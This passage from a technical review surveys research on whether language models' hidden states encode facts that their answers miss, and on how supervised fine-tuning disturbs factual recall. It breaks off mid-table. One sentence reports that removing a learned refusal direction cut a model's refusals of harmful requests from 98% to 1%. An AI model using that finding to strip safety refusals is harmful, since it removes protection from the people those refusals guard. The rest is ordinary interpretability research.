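For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand would appear at least once in 1,000 samples about 63% of the time, so most of these answers were probably even less likely than that. The ranking is unlikely to be luck, because the spouse questions averaged more than 200 distinct candidates each.

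The probe was less useful for choosing answers. Greedy decoding was right 21.2% of the time, compared with 22.3% for choosing the most probable sampled answer and 23.7% for choosing the one the probe scored highest. Choosing a correct answer whenever one was sampled would have reached 44.3%. Adding the reference answer to the samples when it was missing raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%, but this requires knowing the answer in advance.

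### What a probe can learn from its labels

A probe trained on labelled answers may learn something from the labels that the language model does not use or represent as truth. Gekhman and colleagues ruled out the simplest case, in which the probe memorises facts. They used different people and things in the training and test questions, and classifiers trained only on the words or on the model's input vectors scored 49–51% on balanced pairs, while the hidden-state probe scored 64%.

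A probe can also learn from labels what a right answer usually looks like. The right answers in its training data came from greedy decoding, while the wrong ones came from sampling at a temperature of 2, which tends to produce stranger text, so the probe may have learned to rank real names above invented ones. That would help it in the test, because the reference answer is always real and some of the wrong samples may be invented. A stricter test would use the right answers to other questions as the wrong candidates.

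The output scores also had no labelled examples to learn from. A fairer comparison would fit one classifier to the output scores and another to the same scores plus the hidden states. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports this comparison using AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct item scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Adding hidden states raised AUROC by 0.002–0.004 on one task, where the output scores alone were already almost perfect, and by 0.03–0.06 on multiple-choice questions. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the probe signal across 14 models. Both results suggest that hidden states contain some extra information, but much less than a probe's raw accuracy implies.

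The choice of output score can even reverse a conclusion. In the first version of *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) argued that correctness is a recoverable direction in the hidden states. For each of 50 labelled questions, they subtracted the average state for the wrong answers from the state for the right one, and they averaged these differences to get the direction. They chose the option whose state pointed furthest in this direction. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, this raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B from 48% to 80%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, it raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 29% to 80%.

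The newest version is titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. The baseline probably explains the reversal. In the first version, the baseline scored each option separately by its probability after the question. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) contrasts this method, cloze scoring, with lettered scoring, in which the prompt lists all the options and the model chooses a letter. A model may have learned an answer but give its exact wording a low probability, which lowers its score only under cloze scoring. If Qwen also reached 80% with lettered scoring, the knowledge that the direction seemed to reveal would already appear in its answers.

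Other results in the first version also suggested that the labels explained the gains. A direction from science questions raised TruthfulQA accuracy by only 5–13 percentage points in three small models, while one from 50 TruthfulQA questions raised it by 38–45 points. The method may have picked up from the TruthfulQA labels which style of answer scores well on that test. The science direction also didn't help when a model had generated the answers itself. On TriviaQA, using it to choose among five generated answers gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for greedy decoding and 46.7% for a perfect choice.

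In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) tested whether earlier findings hold for more realistic statements. They built some datasets of plausible true and false sentences from tables, and others from models' own answers to questions. Their tests on two open models only partly confirmed the earlier findings, and probes still generalised poorly to text the models had generated.

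Numerical questions provide stronger evidence that hidden states contain knowledge missing from the answers. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) trains linear models on a language model's hidden states, using only a few dozen labelled examples. These linear models often estimate economic statistics more accurately than the language model's text output, especially less common statistics. The labels could help by teaching the linear model a statistic's typical range, but a linear model trained only on other statistics also beat the text output.

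### Familiar associations and true facts

A probe may detect that a model is drawing on something it learned about a subject, whether or not the answer is true. For example, a model that has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" may wrongly complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", relying on a learned association just as it would for a correct answer.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, compared errors of this kind with errors that depended little on the subject. They asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to complete 12,293 factual sentences. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the last position to the subject and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error association-driven. Llama made 1,406 association-driven errors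 and 7,381 other errors.

Cheang and colleagues then trained probes to distinguish errors from correct answers. For Llama, a probe on the last token's state had an AUROC of 0.93 when the errors depended little on the subject, but only 0.69 when they were association-driven. The AUROC for the model's own answer probability fell from 0.86 to 0.49, no better than chance. They conclude that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling learned associations, not whether its answer is true.

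Fine-tuning Llama to refuse questions it had answered wrongly, while keeping its correct answers, ran into the same difficulty. The model refused 82% of new questions of the same type after training on errors that depended little on the subject, but only 33% after training on association-driven errors.

Part of this result is unsurprising because the researchers selected these errors for strong attention to the subject, so an attention-based detector should do poorly on them. But the probe on the last token also did poorly, and changes to the subject's state affected association-driven errors and correct answers in similar ways. The remaining score of 0.69 could still reflect a weak signal of truth.

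Their probes compared answers to different questions, so information about whether a subject was familiar helped a lot. It helps less in Gekhman and colleagues' test, where all the candidates answer the same question about the same subject. Even in that test, a strong association with the subject could be enough to rank a false answer above the true one, or to rank the true answer first.

### Easy questions and hard ones

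One can also predict whether a model will answer correctly by recognising easy questions. Someone with no access to the model might guess that it will do better on capital cities than on record labels. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this by training probes on one model's hidden states to predict whether another model would answer correctly. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and five sets of questions. The probes used only hidden states from the question, taken before the model began to answer.

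On the full test sets, probes on a model's own states had no general advantage. For factual questions, probes on Gemma's own states beat the best alternative by about 0.02 in AUROC, but probes on Llama's and Qwen's own states did no better than probes on another model's. Gemma's states were also the best at predicting the other models' correctness, so their advantage may come from representing questions better.

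The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a sign that Gemma will succeed is usually a sign that Llama will too. This overlap could hide information specific to each model, so Ashuach and colleagues also tested the probes on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own states then had a small but significant advantage (0.015–0.034) in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew with depth, which fits the gradual retrieval of facts from memory. There was no such advantage in mathematics.

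This is evidence of model-specific information, but the signal is too weak for a reliable detector. The published differences imply that probes on a model's own states had an average AUROC of only about 0.50–0.57 on questions where the models disagreed, compared with about 0.75 for Gemma on all TriviaQA questions. The test also puts the other model's states at a disadvantage, because it uses only questions on which the two models had opposite results. Any information those states contain about that model's own success would therefore predict the wrong result for the model being tested.

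*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result without using a second model. Hidden states predicted correctness at most 3 percentage points better than simple features of the prompt, including the question's difficulty category, and the difference was within the noise.

Gekhman and colleagues rank candidate answers to the same question, so question difficulty cannot explain their ranking results. This makes their results better evidence of factual knowledge than those of a probe that predicts success across questions.

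### From a readable answer to a spoken one

Even if a probe detects the right answer itself, the model may not use that information to generate its response. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) studied both whether the first token of the right answer was detectable and whether the model used it. Their main experiments gave 500 factual questions to each of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When a model answered wrongly, they counted the right answer as readable if the middle layers scored its first token above the first tokens of up to eight right answers to other questions of the same type. Because these alternatives are also real names, a preference for real names over invented ones cannot explain the right token's higher score.

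The hidden states were read in three ways. The first method multiplied them by the output matrix, the second did the same after correcting for differences between layers, and the third used a trained probe. Depending on the model and method, the correct answer was readable in 23–43% of failures. With eight rival answers, chance would give about 11%, and a control probe trained on random labels reached 10–15%. The probe trained on the real labels scored 14–21 percentage points higher than this control. All three methods agreed on only 10–16% of failures, so whether an individual answer counts as readable depends heavily on the method.

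To see what would make the model give the right token, they changed its final state. If $h$ is this state and $u$ is a vector of length one in the direction of the right token's output vector, the edit is

$$h' = h + (T - h\cdot u)\,u.$$

The target $T$ is the median value of $h\cdot u$ when the same model answers correctly. Suppose the right token's output vector has length 2, $h\cdot u$ is 5 and $T$ is 8. The edit raises $h\cdot u$ to 8, which raises the token's score from 10 to 16. A competitor whose output vector has a dot product of 0.5 with $u$ gains 1.5, so it would end below the right token if it started at 13, but above it if it started at 15. In the eight models, the original competitor still scored higher after the edit in 7–16% of failures.

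The edit made the correct first token the model's top prediction in 83–92% of failures, while a random change of the same size did so in at most 0.6%. But the complete answer was correct in only 30–38%. Because the edit supplies the correct token, its success does not show that the model already contained the answer. If the edit were releasing an answer already in the model, it should have worked better on readable failures than on unreadable ones. It worked no better on them, and in matched pairs it worked somewhat less well.

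Ruscio and Thompson also found 18–45 pairs per model in which one wording of a question succeeded and another failed. About three quarters of the way through the network, they replaced the failing prompt's last state with the successful prompt's. This restored the right first token in 56–89% of cases, compared with 0–12% when the new state came from a different question. At that depth, the successful state probably already contained the answer, so the replacement may simply have supplied it. Jang and colleagues' replacements avoid this problem, because states from questions about other countries worked almost as well.

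### What a probe can show about fine-tuning

Gekhman and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so they could not show whether fine-tuning created the hidden knowledge. They suggest that post-training may sharpen the output distribution, shifting probability from unlikely answers to likely ones. If a base model gave a wrong answer a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.05, a thousand samples would contain the right answer about 50 times. If tuning then raised all probabilities to the fourth power and rescaled them, the wrong answer would become about 20,000 times as likely as the right one. The right answer would almost never appear, though the hidden states could still distinguish the two.

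Scoring the same candidate answers with a base model and its tuned version would test whether tuning widens the gap between what a linear probe can read from the hidden states and what the model answers. If the probe ranks answers equally well in both models but the output scores get worse, tuning has probably widened the gap. If the probe does worse after tuning, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have forgotten the facts or may now represent them in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

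Probes can show that information about the right answer survives fine-tuning, but not that the model can use it to answer. Even the first conclusion requires controls to rule out that the probe learned the answers from its training labels or is detecting familiarity or question difficulty. To test whether the model can use the information, researchers have to change its answer without supplying the right one, for example by deriving a change to the hidden state from some facts and testing it on others. If this restores answers that the base model gave and the tuned model lost, the tuned model still has those facts, and fine-tuning has made them harder to retrieve. Methods that steer hidden states, covered in a later section, use the same idea to improve answers.

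## What fine-tuning changes in the weights

A tuned model can lose an answer because training altered what a feed-forward cell returns (its value $v_i$), or because it altered when the cell returns it (its key $k_i$). If a small training step changes only the value or only the key of an active cell in a layer without gates, the cell's output for an input $x$ (its coefficient $m_i$ times $v_i$) changes by

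$$\Delta_{\text{value}} = m_i\,\delta v_i \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Delta_{\text{key}} = (x\cdot\delta k_i)\,v_i.$$

Changing a cell's value can push the model towards any word for every input that activates the cell, while changing its key can only change how much of its existing value the cell returns.

The two-cell layer described earlier has the keys (1, 0) for Paris and (0, 1) for Rome. Suppose training has to make it produce Rome instead of Paris for the input (0.9, 0.2). Overwriting the Paris cell's value with Rome's would work, but it would erase Paris from the layer, so no input could retrieve it. Changing the Rome key to (1, 1) would also work, because Rome's coefficient would rise from 0.2 to 1.1, above Paris's 0.9. This change would keep the Paris value in the layer, though fewer inputs would retrieve it. The input (0.9, −0.2) still would, with a coefficient of 0.9 for Paris and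 0.7 for Rome.

### Training keys or values alone

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of updating keys and updating values in *Empirical Study on Updating Key-Value Memories in Transformer Feed-Forward Layers*. They replaced facts in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, for example changing the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Seattle. They used ordinary gradient descent on either the keys or the values of selected layers and froze everything else. The table gives their results for single edits. The last column measures how well each edit preserved the model's behaviour on unrelated prompts.

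| Model | Part trained | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Values | 100% | 98.2% | 6.0% |
| GPT-J | Keys | 100% | 98.4% | 28.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | Values | 100% | 71.0% | 68.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | Keys | 100% | 83.8% | 66.2% |

Training the keys and training the values both always changed the target statement. Edits to the keys carried over better to paraphrases in GPT-2 XL and changed less unrelated behaviour in GPT-J, though most of it still changed. Edits to the values did slightly better on unrelated prompts in GPT-2 XL, but that advantage disappeared when ten edits were made at once (66.7% for values and 73.5% for keys).

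Qiu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with LoRA on six tasks together. At rank 8, the average score was 63% when they adapted the value matrix and 68% when they adapted either of the two key matrices in its gated layers. Value tuning scored more than ten points higher on sorting news articles but 24 points lower on judging whether a sentence answers a question. After instruction tuning, scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, differed by less than one point. The team used the same training settings for keys and values, so some of the keys' advantage may come from settings that suit them better.

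These experiments suggest that controlling existing knowledge is easier than rewriting it, since a key only has to change a dot product while a value has to point in the right direction. But ordinary SFT can change keys, values and attention weights together, so the experiments do not show which of them it changes in practice.

### When more training data lowers accuracy

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, studied ordinary SFT on closed-book questions. They used five models from Meta's LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and questions about Wikipedia facts on 24 topics. They trained the models on questions from ten topics about places and used the other 14 topics as a separate test.

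Before tuning, they measured how reliably each base model completed every fact correctly. They wrote 21 unfinished sentences for each topic, such as "Painblanc is located in", and sampled ten completions of each. They sorted facts into five levels by the share of these 210 completions that were correct: none, up to a quarter, up to a half, up to three quarters, and more than three quarters. In LLaMA-3-8B, about 24% of the training facts were at the lowest level and 10% at the highest. The team then tuned a separate copy of the model on facts from each level, for one pass over the data. They report accuracy as the unweighted average over the five levels of test facts.

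The LLaMA-3 models did best after training on 240 examples, or 30 weight updates at eight examples each. The LLaMA-2 models peaked at other dataset sizes but also declined after the peak. The headline result is that a model trained on 1,920 examples can do up to 14% worse than one trained on 240. This is a difference of 13.7 percentage points between a 1,920-example model trained on facts that LLaMA-3-8B never completed correctly and a 240-example model trained on facts it completed correctly between a quarter and half of the time. When both models trained on facts it never completed correctly, the drop was 8.9 points.

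The decline was also uneven. Most of it came from training on many facts that the model barely knew or did not know, and it appeared on questions about similar topics. In the team's later experiments, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the facts it knew best scored 54.0% after 240 examples and 55.2% after 1,920. On the 14 other topics, none of the five copies of the model lost more than three points between 240 and 1,920 examples.

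The damage was greatest for facts that the base model knew only weakly. After training on 1,920 facts that the base model never completed correctly, LLaMA-3-8B correctly answered 83.5% of test questions about facts at the highest level of mastery, compared with 90.7% after training on facts from the middle level. For test facts that the base model completed correctly up to a quarter of the time, the figures were 16.1% and 36.6%. All the tuned models answered in the same question format, so an unfamiliar prompt cannot explain these differences.

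### Divergence from the base model

To see how tuning had changed the predictions, Ye and colleagues took the ten tokens that a tuned model ranked highest at the start of its answer. They rescaled the tuned model's probabilities for these tokens to sum to one, giving $p_i$, did the same with the base model's probabilities for the same tokens, giving $p'_i$, and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence

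$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i\log\frac{p_i}{p'_i}.$$

The divergence is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities. If only two tokens were possible and the base model gave them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a tuned model that gave them 0.6 and 0.4 would have a divergence of 0.10, and one that gave them 0.2 and 0.8 would have a divergence of 0.83.

On the facts that LLaMA-3-8B had mastered best, the divergence fell as the training set grew from 60 to 240 examples and then rose again, most steeply for models trained on poorly mastered facts. Accuracy fell as the divergence rose. The team takes this as a sign that large shifts in the predictions harm knowledge, but some link is unavoidable. The base model completes these facts correctly more than three quarters of the time, so a model that moves far from its predictions will usually be moving away from the right answer. The measure can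 also miss a serious loss, because it leaves out the right answer if that answer is no longer in the tuned model's top ten.

### Undoing the updates

The next experiment changed the weights directly. For every weight, Ye and colleagues calculated the relative change

$$r_i = \frac{|s_i-p_i|}{|p_i|},$$

where $p_i$ is now the weight before tuning and $s_i$ the weight after it. They set the weights with the largest relative changes back to their original values, with no further training, and tested the model again. The table shows the accuracy of LLaMA-3-8B after tuning on 1,920 examples. The columns give how often the base model had completed the training facts correctly.

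| Weights restored | Never | Up to 25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | Over 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 52.4 | 58.8 | 57.7 | 55.2 |
| 5% | 49.9 | 56.0 | 61.1 | 59.7 | 57.3 |
| 20% | 54.8 | 58.3 | 62.2 | 58.9 | 58.7 |
| 40% | 55.4 | 22.1 | 60.0 | 6.9 | 56.5 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Restoring a fifth of the weights improved all five models. The largest gain was 10.5 points, for the model trained on never-completed facts with 40% of its weights restored. Two of the other models broke down at 40%, and all of them did at 60%. In tests on news summaries and school mathematics problems, restoring up to 10% of the weights did no harm, but restoring 60% reduced both scores to exactly zero. Even an untuned model's summary would normally share a few words with the reference summary, so the partly restored model had probably stopped producing usable text.

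The finding that up to 90% of the updates are unnecessary depends on how one counts them. Restoring 20% of the weights removes about 92% of the summed relative change, but it leaves 80% of the weights at their tuned values. Relative change can also be large for weights close to zero even when they barely move. A move from 0.00001 to 0.00002 is a relative change of 1, while a move from 0.1 to 0.11 is a relative change of 0.1, although it is a thousand times as large. Much of the "90%" may therefore consist of very small movements.

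Feed-forward layers contained 80.5% of the updates that the team classed as redundant. Feed-forward matrices make up about 81% of the weights in each layer of LLaMA-3-8B, so this is about the share that chance would give, and it isn't evidence that redundant updates concentrate where models store facts. The split between keys and values was also close to what their sizes predict, with slightly more in the values.

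### What a recovered answer proves

Restoration adds no new training data, so the recovered answers must come from knowledge the base model already had. This is good evidence that SFT caused some of the tuned models' errors. It is less certain that the tuned model still contained the facts, because restoring a weight could write back information that tuning had erased.

The choice of weights makes that less likely. Weights with a large relative change mostly started near zero, so restoring them mainly removes what SFT added. The facts must then have survived largely in the other 80% of the weights, and the additions were interfering with their retrieval. Results on the training data fit this explanation. For the model trained on facts it had completed 25–50% of the time, restoring a fifth of the weights raised accuracy on those facts from 83.4% to 89.1%. For the model trained on never-completed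 facts, accuracy fell slightly, from 16.6% to 15.2%, as expected if restoration removed a little of what the model had just learned.

A single weight matrix shows how interference can hide a fact without erasing it. Each step of plain gradient descent adds the product of an error vector $e_t$ and an input $x_t$ to the original matrix $W$. The tuned matrix $W'$ then responds to a question $x$ with

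$$W'x = Wx + \sum_t e_t\,(x_t\cdot x).$$

The first term is the original response, unchanged. The second is interference from every training example whose input overlaps with the question, similar to the cross-talk between stored facts described earlier. If the original response puts Paris 1 point ahead of Rome and three training examples each reduce that lead by 0.4, Rome ends up 0.2 ahead. Subtracting the second term restores Paris's 1-point lead.

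But the subtraction requires the original weights, so someone who has only the tuned model cannot separate the two terms, and no prompt is guaranteed to cancel the interference. A fact recovered by restoring weights therefore might not have been recoverable with a better prompt. Restoring weights also cannot fix a gap left by pretraining, since undoing every update would only return the base model, with whatever recall failures it had. Ye and colleagues report averages, so some facts may have become unrecallable while a larger number returned.

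### New facts in old memories

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of fine-tuning a model on facts absent from its pretraining data. They pretrained a small transformer (44 million parameters) on biographies of 64,000 invented people, adapting Allen-Zhu and Li's method so that each biography had new wording. They then fine-tuned it on biographies of different people and repeatedly tested it on the original people.

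Within a few hundred steps, the model lost most of its ability to predict the original people's attributes, while it had learned very little about the new people. It lost more of this ability when there were more new people. Mixing the old biographies into the fine-tuning data helped the model keep more of this ability by the end but did not prevent the initial drop.

The team considered two explanations. The first was that new names might have disrupted attention, so that the model no longer attended to the person's name when predicting an attribute, but the attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning. The second was that learning new associations might have corrupted the old ones in the feed-forward layers. To test this, the team trained a network with 256 feed-forward cells and no attention on 8,192 random key-value pairs, then fine-tuned it on new pairs. It lost the old pairs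 in much the same way. This experiment is an important part of the case because attention patterns show which tokens a model attends to, but not what information it takes from them.

This failure differs from the one Jang and colleagues found with request forms, where the model still completed the original statement of a fact and failed only on some other prompts. Zucchet and colleagues' model failed on biographies, the format in which it had learned the facts, although its attention still went to the right words. Rewording the question is unlikely to help when the model fails even in that format.

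Still, some of the accuracy loss came from interference with the model's knowledge rather than erasure of it. The model kept part of its accuracy on the original people, and in some runs that accuracy rose again later in fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning data didn't include them. In a related experiment that trained on one group of people after another, the model also sometimes recovered knowledge of earlier groups without seeing them again.

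Fine-tuning on people who had already appeared in pretraining caused no such collapse. In one test, it raised a model's recall of the attributes of 120,000 people who had appeared rarely in pretraining from about half to nearly 70%, without a sudden drop elsewhere. The collapse therefore depends on how much of the data is new, and ordinary instruction data should do less damage because pretraining has covered most of its content. The model was also tiny and trained only on biographies. Ye and colleagues' much larger models lost far less when trained on 1,920 facts they had never completed correctly.

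### Which layers change

Three studies from 2026 found that fine-tuning changes a model's internal states most near the end of the network. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared published base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The SFT versions had no later training stages that could confuse the comparison. In the largest model, the similarity between base and SFT representations, where 1 means they match, stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. The team also fine-tuned models themselves, and the attention weights of the 13-billion-parameter model changed about twice as much in the last layer as in the early ones. That measurement did not include feed-forward weights.

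In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, translation, and questions about a given passage. They found the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

Part of this pattern follows from the architecture. A change that an early layer makes to the residual stream carries through to all later layers, so differences between two models can build up with depth even if training changed every layer's weights equally.

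High similarity can also hide changes that matter. The vectors (10, 0.9) and (10, −0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 because the first number dominates, even though the second has changed sign. Chopra (2026) examined this in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, using sparse autoencoders that Google had trained on Gemma-3-1B. After fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the model's raw states at layer 22 of 26 still had a similarity of 0.96 to the originals. The autoencoder features at that layer had a similarity of only 0.56, compared with 0.87 at layer 7. An autoencoder feature is zero below a threshold, so a slight shift can switch it on or off, and the low score does not by itself mean that the model's behaviour changed much.

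Some of the disturbed features had no obvious connection to the task. After training on sentence pairs, four of the ten features that Chopra examined at layer 22 were for computer code. Chopra also concludes that safety training acts on earlier layers than other tasks do, because it disturbed 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the method examines ten features for each unusual direction of change it finds, so those counts represent three directions and one. By the similarity measure, safety training changed layer 22 more than layer 7, as the other tasks did. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the study shows what further SFT does, not how a base model changes.

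### Changed layers and important layers

A layer can change a lot during fine-tuning without the answer depending on it. Li and colleagues estimated the importance of each connection in their tuned models by hiding task-relevant words, such as the answer in a passage, and multiplying the resulting change in activation by how sensitive the output was to that change. The layers with the most important connections were mostly not the ones whose attention patterns had changed most. Fine-tuning on one task also hurt performance on another more when the two shared a larger number of important components, and freezing the shared components during training recovered part of the lost performance. None of their tasks required recalling facts from memory, so the results apply more directly to skills than to stored knowledge.

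Their attention results differ from those of Zucchet and colleagues, who saw almost no change. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average divergence between attention patterns before and after tuning was about 7 to 10, whereas in Llama-2-7B it was at most about 1. The difference between the studies is probably due to the training data. New biographies require the same attention patterns as old ones, whereas attending to different words can help a small model learn to translate or classify.

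Ye and colleagues tested which layers' updates mattered by tuning LLaMA-3-8B on 240 facts, then restoring four layers at a time to their pretrained weights. Restoring any block between layers 4 and 27 changed accuracy by less than three points. Restoring the first four layers reduced it from 59.1% to 2.8% in one model and from 55.3% to 9.8% in another, though a third lost only 5.6 points. Restoring the last four layers reduced accuracy by up to 25 points in some models. The updates that mattered most were therefore at both ends of the network, whereas the other studies found the largest changes in internal states only at the output end. The early layers may have learned to process the question format, which the base model had never seen, but the experiment did not test this.

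The middle layers change little during SFT, but training only some of them can give higher accuracy than training every layer. Zhao and colleagues applied LoRA to selected layers of OLMo 2 and measured accuracy on school math problems. In the 7-billion-parameter model, training only the second of five equal blocks of layers gave 37.5%, compared with 28% for training all layers. The advantage was about three points in the two larger models. They propose that SFT overwrites old information in the top layers and combines new information with old in the middle. Their swapping experiment gives this little support, because exchanging a fifth of the layers between the base and tuned models changed MMLU scores by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points.

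### The same facts in the same places

Meng and colleagues' causal tracing found that models retrieve facts about a subject in the middle layers, so the stability of these layers suggests that SFT leaves most stored facts unchanged. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by comparing the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with their SFT-only versions and final instruct models.

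In one study, researchers asked base and fine-tuned models to judge whether statements were true, using pairs such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". While a model processed the false statement, they replaced one hidden state with the matching state from the true one and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". Repeating this for every layer and token produced a map of the states that carry the fact. In the Llama models, the maps for the base and SFT versions had correlations of 0.98 to nearly 1 on all seven sets of statements, including one that the researchers extracted from the fine-tuning data.

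The maps make the models look somewhat more alike than they are. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues set every effect in the lower half of the range to zero, so positions with weak effects count as identical. Even so, the few positions with strong effects were largely the same across models.

A state from the base model almost always worked when transferred to the tuned model, but a state from the tuned model often failed in the base model. Tuning therefore seems to have added new ways of representing facts without making the old ones unreadable. Similarly, a linear probe trained on the base model's states classified statements as true or false in the SFT model with an accuracy within about two points of a probe trained on the SFT model's own states.

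Post-training changed what determines whether the model answers far more than how it represents whether a statement is true. The team found the direction in the instruct model's states that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Removing it cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the corresponding direction from the base model only cut them to 95%.

These experiments tested whether a model recognises a true statement, which is easier than producing the answer. Most of the statements concerned simple facts, such as which country a city is in. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, SFT did the most harm to facts that the base model completed correctly less than a quarter of the time. A model could stop giving such facts in its answers while the maps for well-known cities stayed the same.

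## Which training examples strengthen or weaken recall

A fine-tuning example can contain a true answer and still make a model worse at answering other questions. Ye and colleagues' models, for instance, did worst after training on facts that the base model had never completed correctly. Earlier studies suggest three reasons. The model may learn to state facts it has no basis for, it may learn to give each answer about as often as it appears in the training data, or it may learn to answer from the type of question and ignore the name in it.

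### Facts the base model does not know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted questions by how reliably a base model answered them before any tuning. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and questions about 12 kinds of Wikidata facts. They asked each question with ten different sets of four worked examples and recorded, for each set, the greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at temperature 0.5.

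A fact was *highly known* if all ten greedy answers were right (24% of questions) and *maybe known* if only some were (23%). The capital of Toledo District in Belize was maybe known, because the greedy answers included both Belmopan and the right answer, Punta Gorda. A fact was *weakly known* if only sampled answers were right (17%) and *unknown* if all 170 answers were wrong (36%).

The team then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other facts. The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes over the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes, it answered every training question correctly, but its test accuracy had fallen, with a larger drop when more of the training facts were unknown.

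A linear formula fits the test accuracy at each stage of training closely ($R^2 = 0.86$):

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}.$$

The two $N$s count the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the dataset. If half the examples are unknown, a model that has learned 90% of the known ones and 10% of the unknown ones should score 39.8%. Once it has learned every example, it should score 36.4%.

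A model trained for 50 passes on known facts lost very little, so long training alone does not explain the fall. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference if training stopped at the peak. But a model makes only small errors on facts it already knows, so training on them changes its weights little, however long it lasts. The harm may come from the large weight changes needed to memorise a new fact rather than from learning to guess, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

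Gekhman and colleagues also trained models on one group of facts at a time. The table gives the models' accuracy on test questions, either at its peak or after 50 passes through the training data.

| Training facts | All questions, peak | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known, 50 passes | Maybe known, peak | Weakly known, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% | 60.1% | 9.0% |
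| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% | 69.9% | 12.1% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% | 59.2% | 8.6% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% | 52.9% | 6.5% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% | 67.6% | 14.1% |

With greedy decoding, the base model always answered the highly known questions correctly. After 50 passes over unknown facts, the tuned model missed 44% of them. SFT clearly caused this loss, but the team did not test the missed facts in a more favourable context, so the model may have forgotten them, or it may still store them but fail to recall them.

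SFT also improved answers about weakly known facts. The base model's greedy answers to these questions were never right, but the model trained on the natural mixture answered 14.1% of them correctly. Some of those answers may be good guesses. SFT barely helped with unknown facts, where no tuned model exceeded 3.2%. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that a model may still encode some of these "unknown" facts. If so, this kind of tuning does little to help the model recall them.

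Training on maybe-known facts gave higher accuracy than training on the best-known facts, mainly because the model then did better on other maybe-known facts. This is likely because the model has almost no error to learn from when it already gives a fact with near certainty.

### Answers that become too common or too rare

Kazemi, Mittal and Ramachandran (2023), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models*, noticed a different kind of error in an 11-billion-parameter T5 model. The pretrained model correctly completed "Marat Makhmutov was born in" with "Moscow". After fine-tuning on data in which Moscow and Baku were each the answer to five birthplace questions, it answered "Baku".

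They call this *Frequency Shock*. Moscow is a much more common answer than Baku in ordinary data, and in LAMA, Petroni and colleagues' collection of facts, it appears 13 times and Baku 4 times. A model fine-tuned on equal numbers of each therefore learns to expect Baku more often than it did after pretraining. Suppose the base model, when asked about Makhmutov, gives Moscow a probability of 0.5 and Baku 0.2. If tuning shifts the expected ratio from 13:4 to 1:1, it multiplies Baku's odds against Moscow by 3.25, from 0.4 to 1.3, and Baku becomes the more likely answer even though the model has received no new information about Makhmutov.

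To measure the effect, the team built three pairs of training and test sets that differ in how closely their answer frequencies match. The table gives the share of test questions for which the model's top answer was right, averaged over types of fact.

| Answers in training and test data | Pretrained model | With worked examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
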